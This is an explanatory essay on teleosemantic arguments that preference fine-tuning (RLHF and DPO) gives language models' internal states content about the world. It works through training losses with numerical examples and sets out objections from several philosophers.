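# Whether preference fine-tuning gives a language model's internal states content about the world: the teleosemantic arguments

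## Mental content, selected functions and how language models are trained

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which a state of a brain or a machine represents what it does because of a history of selection. A state is about flies, for example, because states of its kind persisted in the past by helping to deal with flies. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed the best-known versions in the 1980s, mainly with animals in mind. More recently, some philosophers have applied the theory to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Developers first train these networks on existing text and then on judgements of which of two answers is better. This later training is called preference fine-tuning. The argument examined here is that preference fine-tuning amounts to selection of the relevant kind, so that some patterns of activation inside the network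 (its internal states) come to be about the world and not only about text.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers "Canberra". Many people believe the capital is Sydney, and the words "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together in text. The internal state that led to the answer might represent the fact about Australia, what people believe about Australia, or only which words tend to follow which. These three readings are hard to tell apart when fact, belief and text agree, as they often do. When they disagree, whether the state is correct depends on which of them it has to match.

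### Content and error

The content of a state is what it represents, which determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) explains this in terms of truth conditions, saying that a representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. For example, the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is true if Canberra is the capital and false otherwise.

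Many things carry information without having content in this sense. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, use smoke and fire as a standard case of correlation. The correlation is imperfect, but it is close enough for smoke to serve as a sign of fire. A spectator who sees smoke from a machine at a concert and shouts "fire" has made a mistake, but the smoke itself is not in error, because there was nothing it was supposed to show.

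A theory of content therefore has to allow for misrepresentation, where a state represents things as being a way they are not. The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fails to do this. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who, out of the corner of their eye, sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. We want to count this as an error. But the paper caused the person's cat-state, so the simple theory implies that cat-states represent paper as well as cats, and that the person was right. Every other apparent mistake would also count as correct, because its cause would be added to the content ("cat or crumpled paper"). Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It applies to language models too. If the state behind the answer "Sydney" represented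 whatever caused it, the model could never be wrong about Australia.

A printed sentence plausibly means what it does because speakers understand it in a certain way. But to understand a sentence is to be in a mental state that has content of its own, and if that content also came from an interpreter, we would need another mental state to do the interpreting. Papineau concludes that some states must have their content in their own right. The philosophical question about language models is whether any of their states do, and the fact that users can make sense of the output does not answer it.

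### What a thing is supposed to do

Teleosemantics borrows its standard of error from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept ancestral animals alive and so helps to explain why hearts exist today. In the usual terminology, there was selection *for* pumping and mere selection *of* thumping, which was a by-product. A thing's teleofunction, or what it is supposed to do, is the effect for which selection kept things of its kind in the past.

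"Supposed to" here refers to a history of selection and has no moral force. A trait with such a history can still fail to perform its function. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. Nor does a function have to be what usually happens. As Papineau points out, nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, even though that is their function.

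The selection need not be Darwinian either. Various teleosemanticists have allowed that learning, conditioning and the spread of cultural items can confer functions, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have not agreed on how to define this wider class of processes. Anyone who applies the theory to language models has to rely on non-Darwinian selection, because the models have no ordinary evolutionary ancestry.

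A function is not yet a content. Hearts have functions, and pumping blood is not *about* anything. What representations have in addition is a job that they can do properly only if something else is the case. The stock example is the frog. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and a state of its visual system triggers the snap. Where frogs evolved, enough of those snaps ended with a fly in the mouth, and frogs with the mechanism fed and bred. Now flick a small black pellet past a frog. The same state occurs, out goes the tongue, and the frog gets nothing worth eating. On the simple causal theory the state was accurate, because pellets are among its causes. On a teleosemantic theory it was in error: the mechanism earned its place through the occasions when there was food to catch, and this time there was none. (Philosophers disagree about whether the state represents food,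 a fly, or just something small, dark and moving.)

A state can have content even if it is wrong most of the time. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm so readily that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. The monkeys lose little by looking up needlessly, but may die if they miss an eagle. He argues that the call still means "eagle", because looking up helps the monkey only when there is an eagle. So a language model's factual errors do not by themselves show that its internal states lack content.

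To have content about the world, then, a language model's states would need a *world-involving* function, one whose fulfilment depends on how things are outside language. For the state that produces the answer "Canberra", this would mean that training kept states of that kind because they led to answers that fit the facts about capital cities.

### The grounding problem

The suspicion that a machine given only symbols could not have content about the world is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean something to the system itself, when their meaning seems to be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads only to other strings and never to a horse or a tree. He proposed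 that basic symbols would name categories the system can pick out from its sensory input, and that other symbols would be built from those.

A model trained only on text has no senses. It also does not handle symbols in quite Harnad's sense, since it converts each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with those. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that this seems not to help, because the model only gets from numbers to other numbers, just as the dictionary reader only got from characters to other characters. They argue that one way to connect the numbers to the world is preference fine-tuning, which in their view sets up world-involving functions. They make this claim only about reference, and do not say that the models understand anything or have a conception of truth. Whether they are right depends partly on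 what the training does.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Training begins with a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did:

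L = − Σ log π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. The sum Σ runs over all positions. If the model gave the true next token a probability close to 1, the logarithm is close to 0 and that position adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas a probability close to 0 adds a lot. The program then works out which way to change each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) to lower the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. Repeating this over the whole body of text is called pretraining.

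Suppose, with invented figures, that "the capital of Australia is" is followed in the training text by "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, and that nothing earlier in the passage helps predict which. The model then minimizes its loss by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3. A model that gave the true answer all of the probability would have a higher loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use a similar case to explain why developers train models further. They write that we may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people share, but we do not want it to assert the misconception half of the time.

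A pretrained model is also hard to question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

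Part of that difference comes from instruction tuning. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of questions and requests, each followed by a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. Hired contractors wrote the answers, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. At this stage the model is still learning to reproduce a given text token by token, so if the contractor wrote "Canberra", "Canberra" is the token to predict.

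### Comparisons and the reward model

The next stage of training uses human judgements instead of imitation. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare answers rather than score them individually because people are inconsistent when they assign absolute scores.

Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 raters. To save time, they asked each rater to rank between four and nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare. They told the raters to consider truthfulness, possible harm and what the user seemed to want. When these conflicted during training, they prioritized helpfulness to the user. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

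Human judgements are too slow and too expensive to guide every step of training, so developers train a second network to predict them. This is the reward model. It usually starts out as a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, with the final layer replaced so that it produces a single number where it used to produce probabilities for tokens. That number, r(a), is the reward for answer a. The link between rewards and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

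P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the difference is 0 and the rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either. If "Canberra" has a reward of 2 and "Sydney" a reward of 0, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer "Canberra" about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower −log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), averaged over all the pairs in which a rater chose a over b. Adding ten to every reward would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

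Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models stand in for human raters. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters whose choices were not in the training data with 69.6%. The raters agreed with one another at about the same rate, so there may not have been much more to predict. But a reward model receives only the text of a prompt and an answer. Anything in the model that bears on Australia got there through its own pretraining or through the raters' choices.

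### Training on the reward

Now the language model goes back into training. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally one called PPO) changes the parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable. The whole procedure, from comparisons to this final step, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its aim is to find the model π that maximises

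E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. E is the average over prompts and answers. π_ref is the model at the start of the stage, normally just after instruction tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's answers, and equals 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the formula penalizes this divergence.

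Training has to penalize the language model for straying too far from answers like the ones raters have judged, because the reward model is only a proxy for their judgments. It is accurate for those answers, but it can give high rewards to bad answers that are very different.

The problem has an exact solution, at least on paper. Rafailov and colleagues write it as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

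where π* is the best attainable model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the probability that each answer had before, and scale it up or down according to its reward. Suppose that "Canberra" starts at 0.6 and "Sydney" at 0.4, that there are no other answers, and that the rewards are 2 and 0 as before. With β = 1, "Canberra" rises to about 0.92. With β = 4 it gets only to 0.71. Now give the higher reward to "Sydney", as a reward model might if its raters shared the common mistake. With β = 1 again, "Canberra" falls to 0.17. The formula has no term for which city is the capital, and the fact can affect the result only by way of the rewards.

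The solution describes the trained model's outputs, not the internal states that produce them. It shows that preference fine-tuning reweights answers the model was already disposed to give. An answer that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution round so that it gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). They then put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. (This is fortunate, since computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer.) What remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

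L_DPO = − log sigmoid( β log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)] )

averaged over the recorded pairs, where a is the answer the rater preferred and b the one the rater turned down. Each ratio compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability at the start. At the outset both ratios are 1, the expression in the brackets is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as a gains on b. The changes are largest for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises, DPO has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning stage, so the raters' recorded choices act on the language model without an intermediary. In RLHF proper, a second network comes between them.

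### Current practice

By 2026 preference fine-tuning had become one stage among several. Lambert divides training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and no preferences are used. The third has grown fastest. RLHF and DPO both remain in use, along with several variants of DPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers DPO and the variants KTO, ORPO and SimPO.

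Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This raises a doubt about the teleosemantic argument, because a process that mostly rewarded warmth and tidy formatting would be unlikely to produce functions that involve the world. But InstructGPT differed in more than style from GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Because they compared the finished model with the untuned one, some of the improvement may have come from instruction tuning.

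The raters are also increasingly language models. Developers give a model two answers and a set of written criteria, then train on its choices instead of a person's. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses a list of written principles, is an early and well-known example. Lambert describes a general shift from human to synthetic data. A model that ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" does so based on its own training and the criteria it was given, and nobody need have checked which city is the capital.

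## The argument from preference fine-tuning to content about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière posted a first version of their paper in April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, and published the final one in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. They do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. An internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if a past process selected states of its kind for carrying that information.
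2. People write text in response to the world, so a model trained on text has internal states that carry information about the world at second hand.
3. Fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy selects some of those states for carrying that information.
4. So some internal states of a model with this training are about the world, and not only about text.

Suppose that when someone asks the model for the capital of Australia, a pattern of activation occurs that leads it to answer "Canberra". Suppose also that the pattern carries information about which city is the capital, because the training text did, and that fine-tuning kept the pattern because the answers it led to were true. Then, by premise 1, the pattern is about the capital of Australia. It would be in error if the capital were somewhere else, whatever people wrote.

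The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 is a general theoretical claim that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't defend at length. They take it from what they describe as a broad consensus among philosophers of cognitive science, who agree on which factors matter but not on how to combine them. In the abstract of the published paper, they treat the two conditions as enough for a state to refer to something in the world. In the body, they add that the system must also use the state because of the information it carries.

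Their own example is a group of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. Evolution kept these cells because they fire when there is an edge in the scene and later stages of vision rely on that firing. The cells can also fire at the missing edges in the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. When they do, they misrepresent the scene, because evolution selected them to detect edges.

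### Information at second hand

A model trained on text has no direct contact with Australia, but some of the people who wrote the text have been there, and others have read or heard from people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that text therefore bears the "imprint" of the world, even in the form of its sentences. For example, stories tend to report events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear near each other. If the Australian parliament had stayed in Melbourne, where it first met, people would have written different sentences about the capital, and the model would have ended up with different internal states.

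Words often occur without the things they stand for, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, so one might doubt that the connection is tight enough. People write about coconuts when there are none around, and about past, future and fictional coconuts. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants the word "coconut" to indicate a coconut nearby. It matters less for facts such as which city is a country's capital, because what people write about the capital correlates with which city it is, wherever the writers are. That correlation weakens when many writers are mistaken, as when they take Sydney to be Australia's capital, but premise 2 requires only some information, not perfect accuracy.

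Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that second-hand information can give a language model content about the world, as it does for people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it from books, lessons and the news, but their thoughts are still about uranium. We also learn concepts such as democracy and the university from other people. On this view, a language model is a link in a chain of testimony that starts with people who had contact with the thing.

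Harnad, who posed the original grounding problem, was not persuaded by the preprint. In his blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he agreed that most words can get their meaning through other words, but argued that this cannot go on "all the way down". According to his group's work on dictionaries, someone who had already connected about 1,000 words to things could learn the rest from definitions. He thinks those first 1,000 come from the ability to recognise and handle things. A blind person learns about colours from sighted people by relating what they say to experiences of their own. Someone reading about uranium has already come across metal, weight and danger, but the model has no such experience to draw on.

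So the comparison with testimony is weaker than it first looks. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept part of this. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they call the model's complete dependence on human go-betweens "a substantial difference from the biological case". But they also have an answer to Harnad's proposal. Connecting a word with a sensory state connects one internal state with another, and we can still ask what makes the sensory state about anything outside. They say it is information plus selection. If those two give the sensory state its content, a state that has both should have content whether or not any senses are involved. Harnad would have to show that sensory contact adds something that information and selection leave out.

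Coelho Mollo and Millière also separate *how* a state gets its content from *whether* it has any. The worry about machines was that their states mean only what we read into them. If a model's states refer to uranium because of a history that involves human writers, that history explains how the reference came about, but it doesn't follow that the reference exists only in a human reader's interpretation. The same is true of a student whose knowledge of uranium depends on a teacher.

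The theories behind premise 1 mainly explain *basic* representation, which does not get its content from states that already have content. They can therefore appeal only to things like causes and selection, which have no meaning themselves. The model's training, however, involves states that already have content, because people understood the sentences they wrote and raters understand the answers they judge. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore classify the model's states as non-basic. The argument isn't circular, since the writers' and raters' states can get their content independently of the model. But it does extend the theories beyond the cases they were built to explain, such as edge detectors.

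### What fine-tuning is supposed to add

Almost everything carries information about something, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, so they also need to show that training selected the model's states *for* carrying information about the world. This is hard to show because a language model seems to have only one function, predicting the next token, and how well it does that depends on text alone.

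They respond by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is next-token prediction. An ultimate function is a broader goal it achieves *by* predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately or solving a practical problem. A heart, for example, is supposed to contract and, by contracting, to move blood around the body. If it contracted without moving any blood, it would be failing to perform one of its functions. In the same way, a model that continues a confused tourist's blog post with "Sydney" might predict the text well but still fail to give accurate facts about Australia.

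The distinction allows for functions that involve the world, but it does not show that a model has any. To have them, a model must go through a stage of training in which success depends on more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a simplified example in which a model has already gone through pretraining and instruction tuning. Judges compare pairs of its answers and pick the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else. The model is then trained on these choices with DPO, which raises the probability of the more accurate answers and lowers that of the less accurate ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the training therefore favours internal states that help the model to get things right.

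Some invented figures show where the fact about Australia comes in. Say the model starts out giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and the judges prefer "Canberra". With β = 1, the DPO loss for this pair is 0.69 at the outset. Now consider a change to the parameters that moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. "Canberra" is then 1.5 times as probable as before and "Sydney" a quarter as probable, and the loss comes to

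−log sigmoid(log 1.5 − log 0.25) = log(7/6) ≈ 0.15

so training favours the change. But suppose that Sydney had been the capital. Judges who cared only about accuracy would have chosen "Sydney", and the very same change would have raised the loss to log 7, or about 1.95. Training would have pushed the other way. Whether a change to the model survives therefore depends on which city is the capital, provided that the judges know.

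That is a good reason to think that accuracy judgements give the *answers* a standard outside text, but premise 3 is about the internal states that produce them. A single pair about Australia could teach the model only to prefer the string "Canberra" after a certain question. The case for premise 3 is stronger with many pairs about many countries, including ones where the capital is not the best-known city. The preferred answers then all name capitals, and a state that tracks capitals would help with all of them. Still, the loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, so any internal arrangement that gave the same probabilities would have the same loss.

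Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim in several ways. It covers models whose preference data makes factual accuracy an explicit criterion, and only the subjects on which the data did so. They suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on how the world is, but they rest the argument on accuracy as the clearest case. (They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes do the job by itself, at least in narrow domains such as board games.)

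The model also does not have to be accurate for its states to have content, just as the vervets' eagle alarm does not. If the fine-tuned model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, the defender of the argument wants to say that a state inside it got Australia wrong, not merely that we find its sentence false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models know anything, are conscious, or perform acts such as asserting and promising. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about edges, and the two authors think states in a language model could likewise represent things without knowing about them. They do conclude that if states with content help to cause a sentence, the sentence has a meaning that does not depend on how users interpret it. In the 2026 summary they add that this meaning might not match ours, since a model could track features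 of the world that matter for its reward without categorizing things as people do.

### Parallel arguments about tasks and beliefs

Williams reaches a similar view of fine-tuning from a different theory of representation. On this theory, a set of internal states represents part of the world by sharing its structure, as a map does. In some language models, for example, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activation, so the patterns are arranged a bit like the colours themselves. Matching structure is not enough for representation, though, because such matches are easy to find. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to correspond to distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and nobody would conclude from this that the frog represents asteroids. The system must also exploit the match, which means that the match must help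 explain why the system succeeds at its task.

We then need to know what the task is. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard yet. A model asked for the capital would still answer "Warsaw". That answer is right if the model's task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to say what the capital is. We can't determine from the answer alone which description of the task is correct.

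To decide what task a model has, Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea and looks at what stabilised the model's dispositions in the past. Pretraining rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true, but feedback from raters selects against bad answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness", which includes their being untrue. So a model trained on this feedback can have the task of giving true answers, whereas without it the model's only task is to give probable ones.

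So far Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière. But he does not infer the content of a particular internal state from the task of the whole model. A purely pretrained model might work out the real capital as an intermediate step, then adjust its answer to "Sydney" when the surrounding text seems to come from someone with poor geography. Another model might rely only on statistics about which city names go with which country names. Williams thinks that only experiments on a model's internal states can distinguish these cases. He thinks pairs like Australia and Sydney, or Nigeria and Lagos, make such experiments possible, because the city named most often with the country may not be its capital. He concludes that fine-tuning gives us an additional reason to *expect* states that correspond to the real world. This is weaker than premise 3, and it seems the right strength for an argument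 based only on training, which doesn't show which internal states help the model do its task.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give fine-tuning a different role. They grant that models have internal states that represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. A belief is supposed to be true, and a false one is defective just because it is false. Other representations don't have to be true. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, even if they can't cook.

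Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pretraining probably has no beliefs, even if it has built up a detailed picture of the world in order to predict text. If a simpler but inaccurate picture predicted the text better, that picture would be doing what it was supposed to do, and its inaccuracy would not be a failure. Fine-tuning the model for truthfulness gives its states a new goal, which allows them to become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that pretraining on text chosen for being true might have the same effect, but that pretraining on text that merely happened to be true would not. This is close to the teleosemantic distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* things that have it.

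They use the result to explain why a model should be consistent. The internet contradicts itself, so a model that only had to reproduce it would not need to be consistent. But contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model that is supposed to be truthful goes wrong by having them. If some of its states amounted to the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia and others to the belief that it isn't, that would be a fault in the model, even if the training text contained both claims.

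We can't use this argument to show that models have states about the world, since it assumes that they do. The two arguments also differ on pretraining. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a pretrained model might represent the world without being answerable to the truth. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state represents the world only if some process selected it for tracking the world. The arguments share the claim that fine-tuning for truthfulness changes what a model's states are supposed to do. This claim gets some support from looking plausible to people who start from the nature of belief and not from a theory of content.

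### Is fine-tuning too marginal?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a system's states have meaning. Fine-tuning is not why language models are so impressive. GPT-3 was clearly a good chatbot before it had any fine-tuning, and it beat earlier fine-tuned models on several language tasks. Grindrod argues that we only started asking about meaning because the models were so good, so it would be strange if the answer depended on a procedure that contributed little to their performance and had been around for some time. He isn't claiming that a system must perform well to have meaningful states.

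Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses the question of why the models perform so well with the question of whether their states have content. Simple animals have states with content even though they do nothing very impressive, and a complicated system might do impressive things without having such states. A procedure could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still change the standard by which its states count as correct or incorrect.

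This answers the objection as Grindrod words it. What first made people curious about a system is a poor guide to what gives its states content. The word "marginal" has also aged, since by 2026 developers relied on fine-tuning for much more of what a model can do. (That helps the argument less than one might expect, because the fastest-growing kind uses automatic checks and not preferences.)

A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that preference fine-tuning may come too late and change too little to give a function to states it did not create. Pretraining had already formed most of the states behind the answer "Canberra", and fine-tuning penalises large departures from the model it starts with. In biology, existing traits can acquire new functions. Feathers probably served for warmth or display before they served for flight, and they acquired the later function because helping with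 flight was part of why selection kept and reshaped them. For fine-tuning to give a state a new function in the same way, it would have to keep or adjust the state because of what it tracks, and not just leave it alone. Pointing out that content and performance are separate questions does not show that fine-tuning does this.

Grindrod thinks the words a model writes are meaningful because they belong to a public language that already has meanings, and that we don't need to find content inside the model to explain this.

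### Is the connection borrowed from the raters?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a form of selection but denies that it is the right form. (The journal issue is dated 2023, though the article responds to the 2025 text of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry. The world does the selecting, the frog's body sets the standard, and success means coping with the world. These three features do not occur together in a language model, because selection works through text, the standard comes from the raters' knowledge, and success means producing acceptable language. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics had always assumed that the features occur together, and that nobody noticed the assumption because in animals they always do.

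On this account, very little passes from the rater to the model. A rater reads the answer "Canberra", compares it with what she believes about Australia, and makes a choice. The model gets back a number, or a slightly higher probability for certain words, but not the rater's own connection with the world. So the model's training is linked to the world through the raters, and it selects for text that satisfies people who have such a connection.

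Cojocariu illustrates the point with settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum and "heavy" things weigh less. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and will change only when someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Unlike a frog's detector, which responds to the fly in front of it, the model's states respond to text about a world, and they can stop matching that world without any sign of the mismatch.

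The example shows that a model can be badly out of date, but so can a person. Someone who had not heard about the capital's move to Kraków would go on believing that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, and we would call that belief false but still about Poland. Few of our beliefs about distant places respond to those places from moment to moment, so content cannot generally require such responsiveness. Williams uses almost the same gap between world and text to explain what it would mean for a fine-tuned model to be wrong.

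A borrowed standard is also not obviously defective. If a child in Norway writes in a geography test that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the teacher's red cross brings the child no closer to Australia than a reward brings the model. Yet the child was wrong about Australia and learns to be right about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction between how a state gets its content and whether it has any applies here too. Cojocariu can reply that the child has seen cities and travelled between them, and so has something of its own for the lesson to build on. But that is Harnad's point again, and it would hold even if no raters were involved. The complaint about borrowing then adds little to the demand for direct contact with the world, and that demand needs an argument beyond the fact that philosophers first worked out the theory on frogs and bees.

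These replies leave one part of the objection unanswered. As Hofweber and colleagues note about their own argument, the feedback may connect the model only with what people believe to be true. In the simplified DPO example, the judges know the facts and care only about them, so their choices always match the facts. Real raters make mistakes, and when they do, training follows their choices rather than the facts.

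## Whether gradient training is the kind of selection that gives functions

Even if the judges never made mistakes and always rewarded the true answer, the argument would still require training to select internal states in the sense in which evolution selected hearts for pumping. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that training "is a form of selection", but admit it is less clear whether it is the relevant kind. Training changes a single network in small arithmetical steps and involves no reproduction or death.

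### Which processes confer functions

Natural selection is the standard example of selection that gives functions, and many teleosemanticists add trial-and-error learning. An animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only the lever brings food, so it comes to pull the lever more often. One correct explanation is that pulling the lever gets it food, which is an effect of the behaviour itself.

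Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that natural selection confers functions because it lets us distinguish functions from accidental effects, explain why a trait exists, and make sense of malfunction. If so, any process that lets us do the same should also confer functions, even if it is otherwise very different from natural selection.

Garson concludes that a trait can get a function without reproducing, as long as it has done something that made it last better than an alternative. He calls this differential retention. His main example is synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the 1960s, experimenters covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they stayed that way after the cover came off. Kittens with both eyes covered kept cells that responded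 to both, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The connections from the open eye must have driven the others out. On Garson's view, the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information because doing so let them survive.

Garson does not count every change in the brain as selection. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one cell frequently activates another, and he thinks this alone creates no new functions, because nothing competes. He offers his theory for biological traits, not artefacts, so anyone who applies it to a language model is extending it.

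Williams uses Nicholas Shea's list of three processes that stabilise what a system is disposed to do: natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual organism, and learning from feedback. The second does not require competition. An animal disposed to find food survives and so keeps that disposition. Williams classifies fine-tuning as learning from feedback.

Millikan's theory is stricter about copying. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) explains that, on this theory, a thing has a function of its own only if it is a copy of earlier things or was produced by members of a family of copies. One thing is a copy of another, as a photocopy is of its original, if it has certain features because the other had them, and would have had different features if the other had. Millikan also requires that earlier items with some trait produced the effect that counts as the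 function more often than items without it, and that this correlation helps explain why such items exist now.

### What one update does

Take a model that answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, and let the rewards be 1 and 0. The model computes a score for each answer, called a logit, and converts the logits z_C and z_S into probabilities. With two answers, the probability of "Canberra" is p = sigmoid(z_C − z_S). The expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, which is just p. Its gradient tells us how fast it would rise if we raised each logit a little:

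∂p/∂z_C = p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24

∂p/∂z_S = −p(1 − p) = −0.24

The update therefore pushes the "Canberra" logit up and the "Sydney" logit down by equal amounts.

In practice, the training program estimates these numbers by sampling answers from the model. In the simplest algorithm, if the model produces "Canberra", the program pushes the two logits by +0.4 and −0.4, multiplied by the reward of 1. If the model produces "Sydney", the reward is 0 and the program leaves the logits unchanged. The model produces "Canberra" 60% of the time, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, as before. PPO and similar algorithms add refinements, but they also use answers the model has produced.

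We need questions with different right answers to see what training does to internal states. Suppose a model is trained on questions about whether a given city is the capital of its country. The right answer is yes for half of them ("Is Canberra the capital of Australia?") and no for the other half ("Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"). The model starts out saying "yes" with probability 0.6 whatever the city. It has two internal states, K and U. K is 1 when the city is a capital and 0 otherwise. U is 1 on half the questions of each kind, perhaps because it responds to whether the city comes before the country in the sentence.

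Each state feeds into the "yes" logit through a connection, a parameter that multiplies the state's value. The gradient on a connection is the state's value times the gradient on the logit, which is +0.24 when "yes" is right and −0.24 when "no" is right. K is active on half of all questions, and "yes" is right on every one of them, so its connection gets an average push of 0.5 × 0.24 = +0.12. For U the average is 0.25 × 0.24 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0. The two terms would rarely cancel exactly in a real batch, so U's connection would change slightly, but in no consistent direction.

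The update also reaches K itself. If the connection from K to "yes" has grown to 0.5, the gradient on K's own activation is 0.5 × 0.24 = +0.12 when "yes" is right and −0.12 when "no" is right. The training program passes these values back to the earlier parameters that produce K. If K had wrongly been active for Sydney, they would change so as to make it less active next time. This goes some way towards answering the worry that fine-tuning comes too late to give functions to states that pretraining formed. In this example it strengthens and corrects an existing state because the state matches the rewarded answer. (The example assumes that the model has a state like K to begin with, which only experiments could show.)

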